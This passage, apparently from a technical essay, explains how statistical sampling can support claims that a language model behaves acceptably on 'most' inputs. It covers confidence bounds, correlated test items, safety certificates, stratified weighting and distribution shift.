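Veloso also points out that if a formula G defines a non-empty set of generic elements, "most" reduces to "all" over that set:

∇v φ(v) ↔ ∀v (G(v) → φ(v)).

This is the condition for a representative set, with G in the place of R. Veloso and Veloso (2005), in *On 'Most' and 'Representative'*, extend this approach from ultrafilters to filters. They use *representative predicates* to eliminate the quantifier "most" from sentences of filter logic. They also show that filter logic can be translated faithfully into an ordinary first-order theory about *compatible predicates*, so logicians can use first-order methods to work out what follows from claims about "most".

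A tester can make the same replacement if she can tell which inputs are in R. If R is the set of 100 common request types, she can replace "the assistant handles most types" with "the assistant handles every type on this list" and test each one. If R is "all requests from customers in distress", she first has to decide which requests belong to it, and two testers who decide differently may reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

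## What a random sample shows when "most" is a measure

If "most inputs pass" means that the failing inputs have a total weight of at most ε, a modest random sample can support the claim even when there are far too many inputs to test them all. The tester must draw the inputs independently from the target distribution, and must choose the property and the number of draws before seeing any results.

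### When every input passes

Suppose the claim is false, so the failing inputs weigh more than ε. Each draw then passes with a probability below 1 − ε, and the chance that n independent draws all pass is below (1 − ε)^n. A tester who makes the claim only when all n inputs pass therefore has a chance of at most δ of making it falsely if

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the rule gives these numbers:

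| Claim | Passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| More than half of inputs pass | 5 |
| At least 90% pass | 29 |
| At least 95% pass | 59 |
| At least 99% pass | 299 |
| At least 99.9% pass | 2,995 |
| Fewer than one in a million fail | about 3 million |

For a small tolerance ε, 95% confidence takes about 3/ε tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Confidence of 99% takes about 50% more tests, for example 459 instead of 299 when ε is 1%. Showing that the failure rate is very low takes many more tests, and even a rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures in a billion requests.

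The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the 299 passes support the 99% claim whether there are 1,000 possible prompts or 10^500. The tester can miss some failures because the claim allows them. If "most" were instead defined by a filter whose core contains a million prompts, she would have to try all million.

The tester doesn't need to know the target distribution, as long as she can draw from it. Kuyper and Terwijn explain that this is because the same distribution supplies the sample and determines how much an error counts. A type of request that rarely turns up in the sample also adds little to the total weight.

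A confidence of 95% means that a model that fails on more than 5% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true for a model that passes. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models that each fail on 6% of inputs. About 26 of them will pass all 59 tests by luck, and "at least 95% of inputs pass" will be false for every one of them.

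The tester has to choose the property before drawing the sample, because the prompts in any sample have some property in common. All 59 prompts in a sample share the property "is one of these 59 prompts", but no other prompt has it. A tester who chooses among several properties or models after the test needs a smaller δ for each, which is why *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) divides the error probability by the number of candidates. The tester also has to fix the number of draws in advance, because a tester who keeps going until 59 inputs in a row have passed will eventually succeed with almost any model.

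### When some inputs fail

A sample with a few failures can still support a "most" claim, but the sample must be larger or the tolerance higher. The standard tool is the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the failing inputs have weight q, the chance of seeing at most k failures in n draws is

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) q^i (1 − q)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n draws. This chance shrinks as q grows. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of q at which it has shrunk to δ. *COIN* (2025), which uses the bound to decide which of a model's answers to keep, describes it as the largest failure rate that still makes the observed result plausible. The bound is too low only when a sample contains unusually few failures, which happens with a probability of at most δ. When k is 0, the sum is just (1 − q)^n, so the zero-failure rule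 is a special case.

In the earlier example, 190 of 200 answers were harmless. If 8.3% of all inputs led to harmful answers, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer harmful answers in 200 would be 5%. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 8.3% of inputs get a harmful answer. This supports "most inputs get a harmless answer" at a tolerance of 10% but not 5%, even though exactly 5% of the sample failed. To support the claim at a tolerance of 5%, the sample could have included at most four failures.

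| Failures in the sample | Inputs needed to support "at least 95% pass" | Inputs needed to support "at least 99% pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

A good model is more likely to pass a test that uses a larger sample and allows some failures. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs, so the claim "at least 95% pass" is true. The model has only a 55% chance of passing a test that draws 59 inputs and allows no failures, but about a 98% chance if the test draws 208 inputs and allows up to five failures. Both tests limit the risk of a false claim to 5%.

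### Terwijn's sampling theorem

So far, each input has either passed or failed. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a tester may want to support a claim with two layers, such as "for most inputs, most sampled answers are acceptable". Terwijn proved a theorem for sentences of this kind. In his logic, where "for all" allows exceptions of weight ε, a tester can decide any sentence with n quantifiers, with an error probability of at most δ, from

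((1/ε) ln(n/δ))^n

draws. She draws (1/ε) ln(n/δ) values for the first variable, then the same number of values of the second variable for each of those, and so on. She then checks whether the sentence is true of the sample, as if nothing else existed.

With one quantifier and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 60 draws, almost the same as the zero-failure rule. With two quantifiers, it gives 20 × ln(40) ≈ 74 draws for each. The tester therefore draws 74 inputs, collects 74 answers to each, and makes the claim if all 5,476 answers are acceptable. Terwijn notes that each variable can have its own distribution. This test needs that because the inputs come from users and the answers come from the model.

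This follows from applying the zero-failure rule twice. If the claim is false, more than 5% of inputs get an unacceptable answer more than 5% of the time. The chance that 74 draws miss all of these unreliable inputs is at most 0.95^74, or 2.2%. If the tester draws one, the chance that all 74 answers to it are acceptable is also at most 2.2%. The chance that she wrongly makes the claim is therefore below 4.5%.

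The number of answers in the theorem is sufficient but larger than necessary. If the claim is false, a random answer to a random input is unacceptable with a probability above 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. By the zero-failure rule, 1,197 inputs with one acceptable answer each are enough to support the claim. This design needs less than a quarter as many answers as the theorem's but 16 times as many inputs, so the better choice depends on whether inputs or answers cost more.

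The stated number of draws is too small for some sentences that begin with "there is". For example, suppose the model behaves well on 94.9% of messages under every system prompt. At a tolerance of 5%, the sentence "there is a system prompt under which the model behaves well on most messages" is then false. If a tester draws 74 system prompts and 74 messages for each, any given system prompt has only a 2% chance of showing good behavior on all 74 messages, but there is about a 79% chance that at least one system prompt will, which would lead the tester to accept the false sentence. Terwijn's proof counts the error for a single candidate, but the procedure lets the tester pick the best of 74. Drawing about 160 messages per system prompt would reduce the chance of this mistake to about 2%.

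### Near the threshold

Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer 1% of the time, whatever the input. "For most inputs, most answers are acceptable" is true at a tolerance of 5%, but the model has practically no chance of giving 5,476 acceptable answers in a row. Terwijn's procedure will almost certainly return the negation of the sentence, which in his logic means only that some input gets some unacceptable answer. That is also true, so the result is not an error.

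The two verdicts overlap so that the tester never has to decide a borderline case. She needs to recognize only failure weights above ε, and a sample without failures is unlikely at those weights.

If every case had exactly one correct verdict, no finite sample would be enough to reach it reliably. Suppose one model fails on exactly 5% of inputs, so "most inputs pass" is true at a tolerance of 5%. A second model behaves identically, except that it also fails on an extra set of inputs with a total weight of one in a million, so the claim is false. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing any from the extra set, and if she draws none, she sees the same results for both models. If her method correctly accepts the first model 95% of the time, it must wrongly accept the second at least 94.9% of the time. A larger sample would help with these two models, but for any sample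 size, a small enough difference between models creates the same problem.

Distinguishing a failure weight of 5% from one of 6%, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 5,600 draws. Distinguishing 5% from 5.1% takes about 520,000. A tester who can't make that many draws can report that the test is undecided. In the example with 10 failures in 200 draws, the 95% upper bound is 8.3% and the corresponding lower bound is 2.7%, so the sample doesn't show whether the failure weight is above 5%.

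### When the draws are not independent

These numbers assume independent draws. Suppose a tester writes 13 versions of each of 23 questions and the model passes all 299 tests. If the versions of a question always pass or fail together, she has made only 23 independent draws. Her results then support a pass rate of about 88%, not 99%.

Usually, related questions agree only partly. Survey statisticians measure the agreement with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if questions from the same group are no more alike than others and 1 if they always give the same result. With m questions per group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

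1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of questions by this factor gives roughly the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions. With a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the draw was 10 versions of each of 10 templates. Error bars that treated the 100 problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the score for the whole collection 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with 10.

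By the textbook formula, those 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The formula underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by up to 21%, because it ignores that Qiu drew templates without replacement from a limited pool. When he took this into account, his predictions came within a few percent of the measured values.

Questions about a shared text cause the same problem, as do translations of one question. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. Dividing the adjusted error by the unadjusted one and squaring the result gives the design effect, which we can use to estimate how many independent questions each test is worth.

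| Test | Questions | Groups | Adjusted ÷ unadjusted standard error | Worth about this many independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,890 |

The threefold ratio in Miller's data comes from questions that share a passage. *evalci* (2026), a software package for such calculations, instead attributes it to repeated answers to the same question.

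Repeated answers need their own treatment. If a model gives 300 acceptable answers to one prompt, the tester has good evidence about that prompt and almost none about other prompts. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n,

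where n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers to each. More answers reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions also halves it, with half as many answers in total. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the error bar from those averages, instead of pooling all the answers as if they were independent.

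He also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behavior under test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds a safety reason. It compares *greedy* answers, in which the model always picks the most likely next word fragment, with repeated random answers, and finds that greedy testing underestimates risk. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability q, the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer may well pass a greedy test, but if 100 users send it, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%.

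### The dispute over error bars

Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score, along with the number of questions and, where relevant, the number of groups. He calculates a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. He uses this normal approximation because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a pass-or-fail test, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of passes and n is the number of questions.

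Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many important tests are too small for this method. If a model passes every question, even on a three-question test, then s = 1, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. They also simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the test results, also performed poorly on small tests.

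The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Miller relies on a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use. For the sample with 10 failures in 200, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 7.5%, while the exact method gives 8.3%. The gap matters most when failures are rare, which is what developers hope for.

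For general use, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's 1927 interval, or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all possible scores as equally likely. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide, but its width ensures that it achieves at least its stated coverage for every possible failure rate, while the alternatives can fall short for some. With no failures, a one-sided Wilson bound supports the claim "at least 95% pass" after 52 passes, but a model that fails on just over 5% of inputs has a 6.9% chance of passing 52 tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for describing a score, but a developer who promises that the risk of a false claim is at most 5% should use Clopper–Pearson.

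In their simple form, these three intervals don't account for groups of related questions. Miller's adjustment does, but Bowyer and colleagues find that it also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations, only the intervals from a Bayesian model with separate scores for each group contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

When there are very few groups, the test results contain almost no information about how much groups differ. Qiu shows this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. He drew 40 tasks from two projects and used a bootstrap that resampled whole projects. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and never did when the tasks came from a single project. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from the published results of 10 other systems and widened the ordinary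 intervals accordingly, they contained the true score 94–95% of the time. This method didn't work as well on the mathematics problems when he counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

### Certificates for a stated distribution

Some researchers now use these bounds to issue *certificates*, statements about how a model behaves over a precisely defined distribution of prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) certified five publicly downloadable models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In its privacy test, the prompt lists five names with their email addresses and then a sixth name, and the model fails if it reveals an address from a leaked collection of Enron emails. The other two tests cover insecure code and toxic text.

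Each test combined 32 or 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 system prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. The target distribution gives every combination equal weight, and 300 combinations were drawn independently. A prompt is *risky* if the model's answer has more than a 10% probability of breaking the rule, and *safe* otherwise.

Wadhwa and colleagues calculate bounds on that probability from the model's own probabilities for each next word fragment, instead of estimating it from sampled answers. Their program explores the possible answers, starting with the most likely, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that break the rule and those that don't. Once the first total exceeds 10%, the prompt is certainly risky, and once the second reaches 90%, it is certainly safe. If the program runs out of time first, the prompt stays undecided and counts as not risky. The Clopper–Pearson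 bound then turns the number of risky prompts in the sample into a lower bound on their share of the whole distribution.

In the privacy test, at least 42% of the prompts are risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. For insecure code, at least 27% of prompts are risky for every model, and at least 46% are for Llama 3.3 70B, which does worst. For toxic text, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three worst models. The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tests, but the detailed results support it only for privacy.

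These certificates give only a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, so they can show that a model is bad but not that it is good. On toxic text, the test classed Qwen3-4B as safe on 142 of the 300 prompts and risky on 54, and left 104 undecided. The number of safe prompts could therefore be from 142 to 246, so even for this model the test doesn't establish whether most of the prompts are safe.

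The certificates also cover only answers of at most 16 word fragments in the privacy test and 32 in the others, generated at temperature 1 and judged by one automatic checker per test. A toxic passage that begins after this limit wouldn't count. The 300 draws are independent, but they all use the same 32 or 50 basic requests, so they provide at most 50 independent examples for drawing conclusions about other requests.

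*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. The programmer describes possible situations as a network of connected items, and the program picks random parts of the network and turns them into prompts. A tester can then draw independent prompts, count the acceptable responses and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. In one test, the model Qwen-VL received images of driving scenes and had to suggest what the car should do. For right turns in rainy weather, Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe. This result applies to scenes that their program generates. The interval doesn't show whether those scenes resemble what a car's cameras would record.

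An error limit certified on one set of questions can fail on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines models that answer only when their stated confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the question on. The cutoff was chosen on school science questions to keep the error rate below 20%, but Qwen2.5-7B had an error rate of 30.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

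## When one evaluation set can stand for a whole distribution

A fresh random sample can support a claim about one property that the tester chose in advance. But testers usually build one evaluation set and use it to measure many properties of many models, so the results have to be roughly right for all of these measurements at once.

### No set works for every property

Let R be an evaluation set and μ the target distribution. Suppose a model passes on every input in R and fails on every other input. It scores 100% on R, but its true pass rate is μ(R), the probability that μ assigns to R, so the score is too high by 1 − μ(R). Giving the tested inputs unequal weights doesn't change the score, because the model passes all of them.

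So R can represent every property to within ε only if its inputs have a total weight of at least 1 − ε. If no single prompt makes up more than one in a million requests, an error of at most 3 points requires at least 970,000 different prompts. With any smaller set, a program that stores the test answers and outputs nonsense for everything else would get a perfect score but fail on more than 3% of requests.

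An evaluation set can therefore be representative only relative to a class of properties. This is consistent with the results about random samples, which concern a property fixed before the draw.

When Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical bureau, proposed sampling to his colleagues in the 1890s, he compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one. If the contents matched wherever he had looked in both, he thought he could infer the rest of the large barrel from the small one. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call a match on every variable at once the "universal representativeness ideal". They explain that it is impossible because nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. They cite a Jorge Luis Borges story about a group that founds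 a congress to represent all people. The group can't settle whether a member represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and it finds that only the whole world would be a perfect congress.

### A fixed list of properties

A finite list of properties is much easier to represent. For one property, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the pass rate in n independent draws differs from the true rate by more than ε to

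2e^(−2nε²).

For k properties, the chance that at least one rate is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. It is therefore at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

At an error of 3 points and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Properties fixed in advance | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 |
| 100 | 4,608 |
| 10,000 | 7,167 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,725 |

Multiplying the number of properties by 100 adds only about 2,560 draws, but halving the error to 1.5 points quadruples the number of draws.

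The properties can belong to different models. A tester who compares 20 models on five criteria measures 100 properties, and 4,608 draws are enough for all of them. Any property that holds on at least 93% of the sample then holds on at least 90% of all inputs, with a 5% chance that this fails for at least one of the 100. Combinations of criteria also count as properties. There are 1,023 ways to choose one or more of ten criteria, and 5,900 draws are enough to estimate how often a model meets every criterion in each combination.

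A tester checking a list of 100 properties needs far fewer draws if she makes claims only about the properties that show no failures in the sample. With 250 draws, she can claim with 95% confidence that every one of those properties fails on at most 3% of inputs.

The list of models must not depend on the evaluation set. It can include a model trained later without any knowledge of that set, but not one that a developer has adjusted to raise its score on the set.

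### Infinitely many properties

Suppose a program gives each prompt a risk score between 0 and 1. After a test, an analyst looks for the range of scores in which the model does worst. She could pick any of infinitely many ranges, so the formula for k properties doesn't apply.

But most of those ranges are indistinguishable on a finite sample. If 1,000 prompts have different scores, ranges can pick out only 500,501 of their 2^1000 subsets. The *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, measures how restricted a class is in this way. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if every possible division of the set into passes and failures matches some property in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

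The class "the score is at most t" has VC dimension 1. A threshold t can be chosen to pass or fail any single prompt, but given two prompts with different scores, no threshold passes the riskier one and fails the safer one. Ranges of scores have VC dimension 2, because no range contains the lowest and highest of three scores without the middle one. *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling* (2011) also uses intervals as its example and notes that an arbitrarily large family of sets can have a bounded VC dimension.

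Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017), in *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets*, list the dimension of many geometric classes, which carry over to prompts that have several scores.

| Class of properties | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| One score lies in some range | 2 |
| Each of two scores lies in its own range | 4 |
| A weighted sum of d scores exceeds some cutoff | d + 1 |
| Two scores, plotted as a point, lie in some convex region | infinite |

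The last class has no limit. When the points for a set of prompts lie on a circle, the polygon whose corners are any group of those points leaves out all the others. The class of all properties also has no limit, unless the set of inputs is finite.

Mustafa and Varadarajan define an *ε-approximation* of a finite set as a subset in which the share of members with each property in the class is within ε of the share in the whole. This is what it means for an evaluation set to be representative to within ε, when all inputs count equally. For a class of VC dimension d, a random subset is an ε-approximation with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is

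c (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where c is a constant. Neither the number of inputs nor the number of properties appears in the formula. *On Communication Complexity of Classification Problems* (2017) gives the corresponding result for independent draws from any distribution, where about d/ε² draws are enough. The theorem doesn't specify c, so it shows how the sample must grow but not exactly how large it must be. For the class "the score is at most t", the exact bound is known, and 2,050 draws are enough for an error of 3 points, just as for a single property.

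The analyst can apply this to language models even though the inputs on which they fail don't form any simple pattern. Her properties have the form "the model fails and the score lies in this range". If the model is fixed before the draw, this class has VC dimension at most 2. The dimension becomes a problem when the model can vary, because models with billions of parameters can produce an enormous variety of failure patterns.

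An error of 3 points can be too coarse for her purpose. If a range of scores contains 5% of traffic, she may not be able to tell from the sample whether the model fails on none of those requests or on half of them. A *relative approximation* keeps the error proportional to the weight of the property, down to some minimum weight p. *Journey to the Center of the Point Set* (2017) gives a sample size for this that grows with 1/p, whereas an ordinary approximation fine enough for weights near p needs a sample that grows with 1/p². For 100 fixed properties, estimating every weight above 1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 62,000 draws, while estimating every weight to within 0.2 points takes about a million by the formula for k properties.

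Choosing the inputs deliberately can further reduce the number needed. If the tester knows how risk scores are distributed over traffic, she can sort the traffic by risk score, divide it into 17 equal parts, and take the middle prompt of each. For every cutoff t, the share of these 17 prompts with a score of at most t is within 3 percentage points of the share of all requests with a score of at most t. This guarantee doesn't cover other properties, such as how often the model refuses.

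### What statisticians mean by a representative sample

A tester who draws 4,608 inputs at random has a 95% chance of getting an evaluation set that is accurate on all 100 of her properties, but she can't tell by looking at the set whether it is. The statistician Alan Stuart called this the central paradox of sampling. We can compare a sample with the population only on details we already know, and if we knew everything about the population, we wouldn't need the sample.

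The phrase "representative sample" does not distinguish a good procedure from a good result. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller traced its uses in four papers in 1979 and 1980. According to *Statistics and language*, they gave nine definitions and found all nine in common use. Chasalow and Levy summarize several of these definitions, and the table applies those to test sets for an assistant.

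| Sense of "representative" | A test set that fits it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The developer calls the prompts representative and gives no details | Everything |
| Absence of selective forces | A program picks requests from the log at random | Whether this particular draw was unlucky |
| Miniature of the population | The shares of languages and topics match the traffic | Whether anything else matches |
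| Typical cases | An ordinary request of each common type | How the model handles unusual requests |
| Coverage | At least one request of every type | How much each type should count |

*The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes nineteenth-century surveys in official statistics that collected information only on typical people, following Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man". A test set of typical requests similarly leaves out unusual ones, and a model's worst failures may well come from those.

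In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. He thought a "generally representative sample" was difficult to define, but that a representative method could be defined as one that gives accurate estimates on average and lets the user calculate their precision. *Statistics and language* gives an example of the difference. If we draw five values at random from a symmetric distribution, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five lie above the mean. Many people would call that sample unrepresentative, although the method is sound. If random sampling guaranteed a value on each side of the mean, the mean would always lie between the smallest and largest values, and we could state a range for it with complete certainty.

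Other definitions make representativeness depend on the sample's purpose. The chemists' union IUPAC defines a representative sample as one from a sampling plan "that can be expected to adequately reflect the properties of interest". On his statistics blog, Andrew Gelman (2023) suggests that a sample is representative if it is useful for representing the population. A reader who works on survey sampling replied that a term without a formal definition sounds technical but means nothing. That objection is fair when a developer writes only "representative prompts", but it no longer applies once the developer names the target distribution, the properties of interest, the permitted error and the way of choosing prompts.

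### Strata and weights

Neyman's approach allows a sample that is deliberately unlike the population. A tester can divide the inputs into groups, or *strata*, test each group separately and combine the results with the right weights. If stratum h has weight w_h in the target distribution and its sample has pass rate p_h, the estimate of the overall pass rate is

w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_m p_m.

This estimate is correct on average for every property if three conditions hold:

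1. Every input belongs to exactly one stratum, apart from inputs with total weight zero.
2. The tester knows the weight of each stratum.
3. Within each stratum, she draws at random in proportion to the target distribution.

Survey statisticians have long insisted on similar conditions. Leonard Tippett stated in 1952 that a sample can be representative only if all parts of the population have a chance of being sampled (quoted by Langer Research, a polling firm).

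In the example of the 1,000 request types, common types make up 90% of traffic and rare types 10%. Suppose a tester draws 100 common requests and 100 rare ones, and the assistant handles all the common ones and 33 of the rare ones. The raw pass rate is 133 out of 200, or 66.5%. Weighting each group's pass rate by its share of traffic gives an estimate of 90% × 100% + 10% × 33% = 93.3%. Rare requests are overrepresented in the sample, but the weighting corrects for this. The sample also shows how badly the assistant does on rare requests, and does so more precisely than a random sample of 200, which would contain only about 20 of them.

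The estimate still has sampling error, even though no common request failed in the test. With exact binomial bounds and an error probability of 2.5% for each stratum, up to 3.6% of common requests and 76% of rare ones could fail. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the assistant handles at least 89% of requests.

If the strata don't cover all the inputs, the result can be wrong by as much as the share they miss. For example, if 2% of traffic is in Swahili and the test set has no Swahili requests, the tester can only narrow the overall pass rate to a range 2 percentage points wide, even without sampling error.

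Strata work best when they don't overlap, unlike designated sets, which need suitable overlaps to define a filter. If medical requests and Swahili requests are separate strata, medical requests in Swahili are counted twice, so the two weights can add up to more than the weight of the combined group. The tester can avoid this by using three strata: medical requests in Swahili, other medical requests and other Swahili requests.

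If all the inputs in each stratum pass or fail together, one input from each stratum, weighted by w_h, gives the exact pass rate, and that input need not be chosen at random. The same set is representative for every property that has the same value for all inputs in a stratum, but its estimate may be badly wrong for any other property.

Survey researchers also adjust weights after collecting the data, so that the weighted sample matches known facts about the population, such as its age distribution. *R-indexes for the comparison of different fieldwork strategies and data collection modes* cites a definition by Jaroslav Hájek under which this adjustment makes the estimates representative for the matched variables. A test set reweighted to match traffic by language is representative for language. How accurately it measures refusals depends on how closely refusals correlate with language.

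### Carrying a result to another distribution

The eighteenth-century statistician Willem Kersseboom compiled life tables for well-to-do people in the Netherlands. According to Bethlehem, Kersseboom mistakenly applied them to the whole population. His data included no poor people, so no calculation on the data could have corrected the error.

A result from a test distribution P can carry over to a target distribution Q only if Q puts no weight where P puts none. Otherwise, the model could fail on every input that P leaves out without affecting the test result.

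Suppose also that Q gives each input at most B times the weight that P gives it. Any set of failing inputs then weighs at most B times as much under Q:

Q(failures) ≤ B × P(failures).

A failure rate of 1% in the test means a failure rate of at most B% in use. If B is 4, the limit is 4%, but if B is 100 or more, the test gives no useful limit.

In the earlier case where rare requests grow from 10% of traffic to 40%, each rare request gets four times its old weight and each common request gets two thirds of its old weight, so B is 4. The assistant failed on 6.7% of the old traffic, so it fails on at most 26.7% of the new traffic. It fails on exactly that share because all its failures are on rare requests.

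To support a claim at tolerance ε under the target distribution Q, a tester therefore needs a tolerance of ε/B under the test distribution P. For "at least 95% pass" with B = 4, she needs 239 passes without a failure instead of 59. If a share u of the target falls outside the test distribution, she has to add u to the limit on the failure rate. For example, if the failure rate in the test is 1%, B is 4 and 5% of the target is untested, the failure rate in use could be as high as 9%.

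If the tester knows the ratio of the two weights for every input, she can do better than a limit. *Importance weighting* multiplies each test result by the ratio for its input and averages the products, which gives more influence to inputs that are more common in the target. The estimate becomes less precise when the weights are uneven. For results with weights v_1, v_2 and so on, a standard approximation of how many direct draws from the target they are worth is

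(sum of the v_i)² / (sum of the v_i²).

Suppose the old traffic supplied 100 results, 90 on common inputs with a weight of 2/3 each and 10 on rare inputs with a weight of 4 each. Together they estimate performance on the new traffic about as precisely as 50 results drawn from it would, because the 10 rare results now carry 40% of the total weight.

### Weighting methods for language models

Testers rarely know the ratio for individual prompts because almost every prompt is new, so they have to group prompts by features such as language and topic, or by numbers that a program calculates from the text. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that methods of this kind usually assume that the mix of features changes while the chance of each outcome, given the features, stays the same. Its own method handles cases where the population changes and the data also become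 faulty. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) calculates usage-weighted scores for language models under the same assumption, and also assumes that the target contains no kind of prompt that the test lacks.

The assumption is easy to satisfy if the features include the whole input and the model and grader stay the same. It can fail badly if the features leave something out. Suppose a model passes 95% of simple requests in Swahili and 50% of legal ones. In the test, 80% of the Swahili requests are simple and 20% are legal, so the model passes 86%. In use, the proportions are reversed, so it passes 59%. A tester who weights her results only by language will still estimate the Swahili pass rate at 86%.

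*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) derives limits on how bad performance could be for a given strength of the omitted variables, because the usual adjustments handle only the variables that the tester has observed. In the simplest form of this idea, if the tester in the example accepts that no kind of Swahili request is more than four times as common in use as in her test, the failure rate could be at most 56%, four times the 14% in her test. The true rate is 41%. The test results don't show that four is the right number, so she has to defend it on other grounds.

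Even when the assumption holds, estimating the weights from text is difficult. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies tests in which people rate a model's answers. The raters may differ from the eventual users, the conversations may differ from those in use, and some raters drop out. The paper's method combines weighting with a second model that predicts the human ratings, partly from the ratings of a language model playing a particular kind of person. It is *doubly robust*, meaning its intervals are valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough.

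They tested it on artificial data and on two collections of real conversations, PRISM and DICES, in which they controlled how the test and target differed. In PRISM, for example, the test conversations came from users asked to raise controversial topics, and the target conversations came from users given no such instructions. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, and real people supplied those for DICES. The table shows how often intervals that should contain the true average 95% of the time did so, averaged over all conditions.

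| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Predictions alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, two parts of the weights learned separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Weighting alone could make the estimate less accurate. On PRISM, where ratings ran from 1 to 100, it missed the true average by about 25 points, while the plain average missed by 1.3. The best method came close to 95% on PRISM but fell short on DICES. This method assumes that the same kind of rater gives the same kind of text the same ratings in both settings, that the test includes every kind of rater and text found in the target, and that raters of every kind sometimes finish. It also assumes that, among raters with the same characteristics rating the same text, dropping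 out is unrelated to the rating they would have given.

A test always comes before the use it is supposed to predict, which creates a further gap between the two. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that recent results predicted a model's later performance better than an average over all past results, and that forecasts which took time into account led to better choices between models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared users' prompts with the data developers had used to train models to follow instructions, and found that larger differences were associated with worse performance after release. If failures are concentrated on the prompts that are becoming more common, the true failure rate may be close to the limit of B times the old one, as in the example of the rare requests.

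### Small versions of a benchmark

Large collections of test questions, or *benchmarks*, are expensive to run, so researchers look for small subsets that reproduce the full score. One way is to run several existing models on the whole benchmark and group questions that the same models passed. The small version contains one question from each group, weighted by the group's size.

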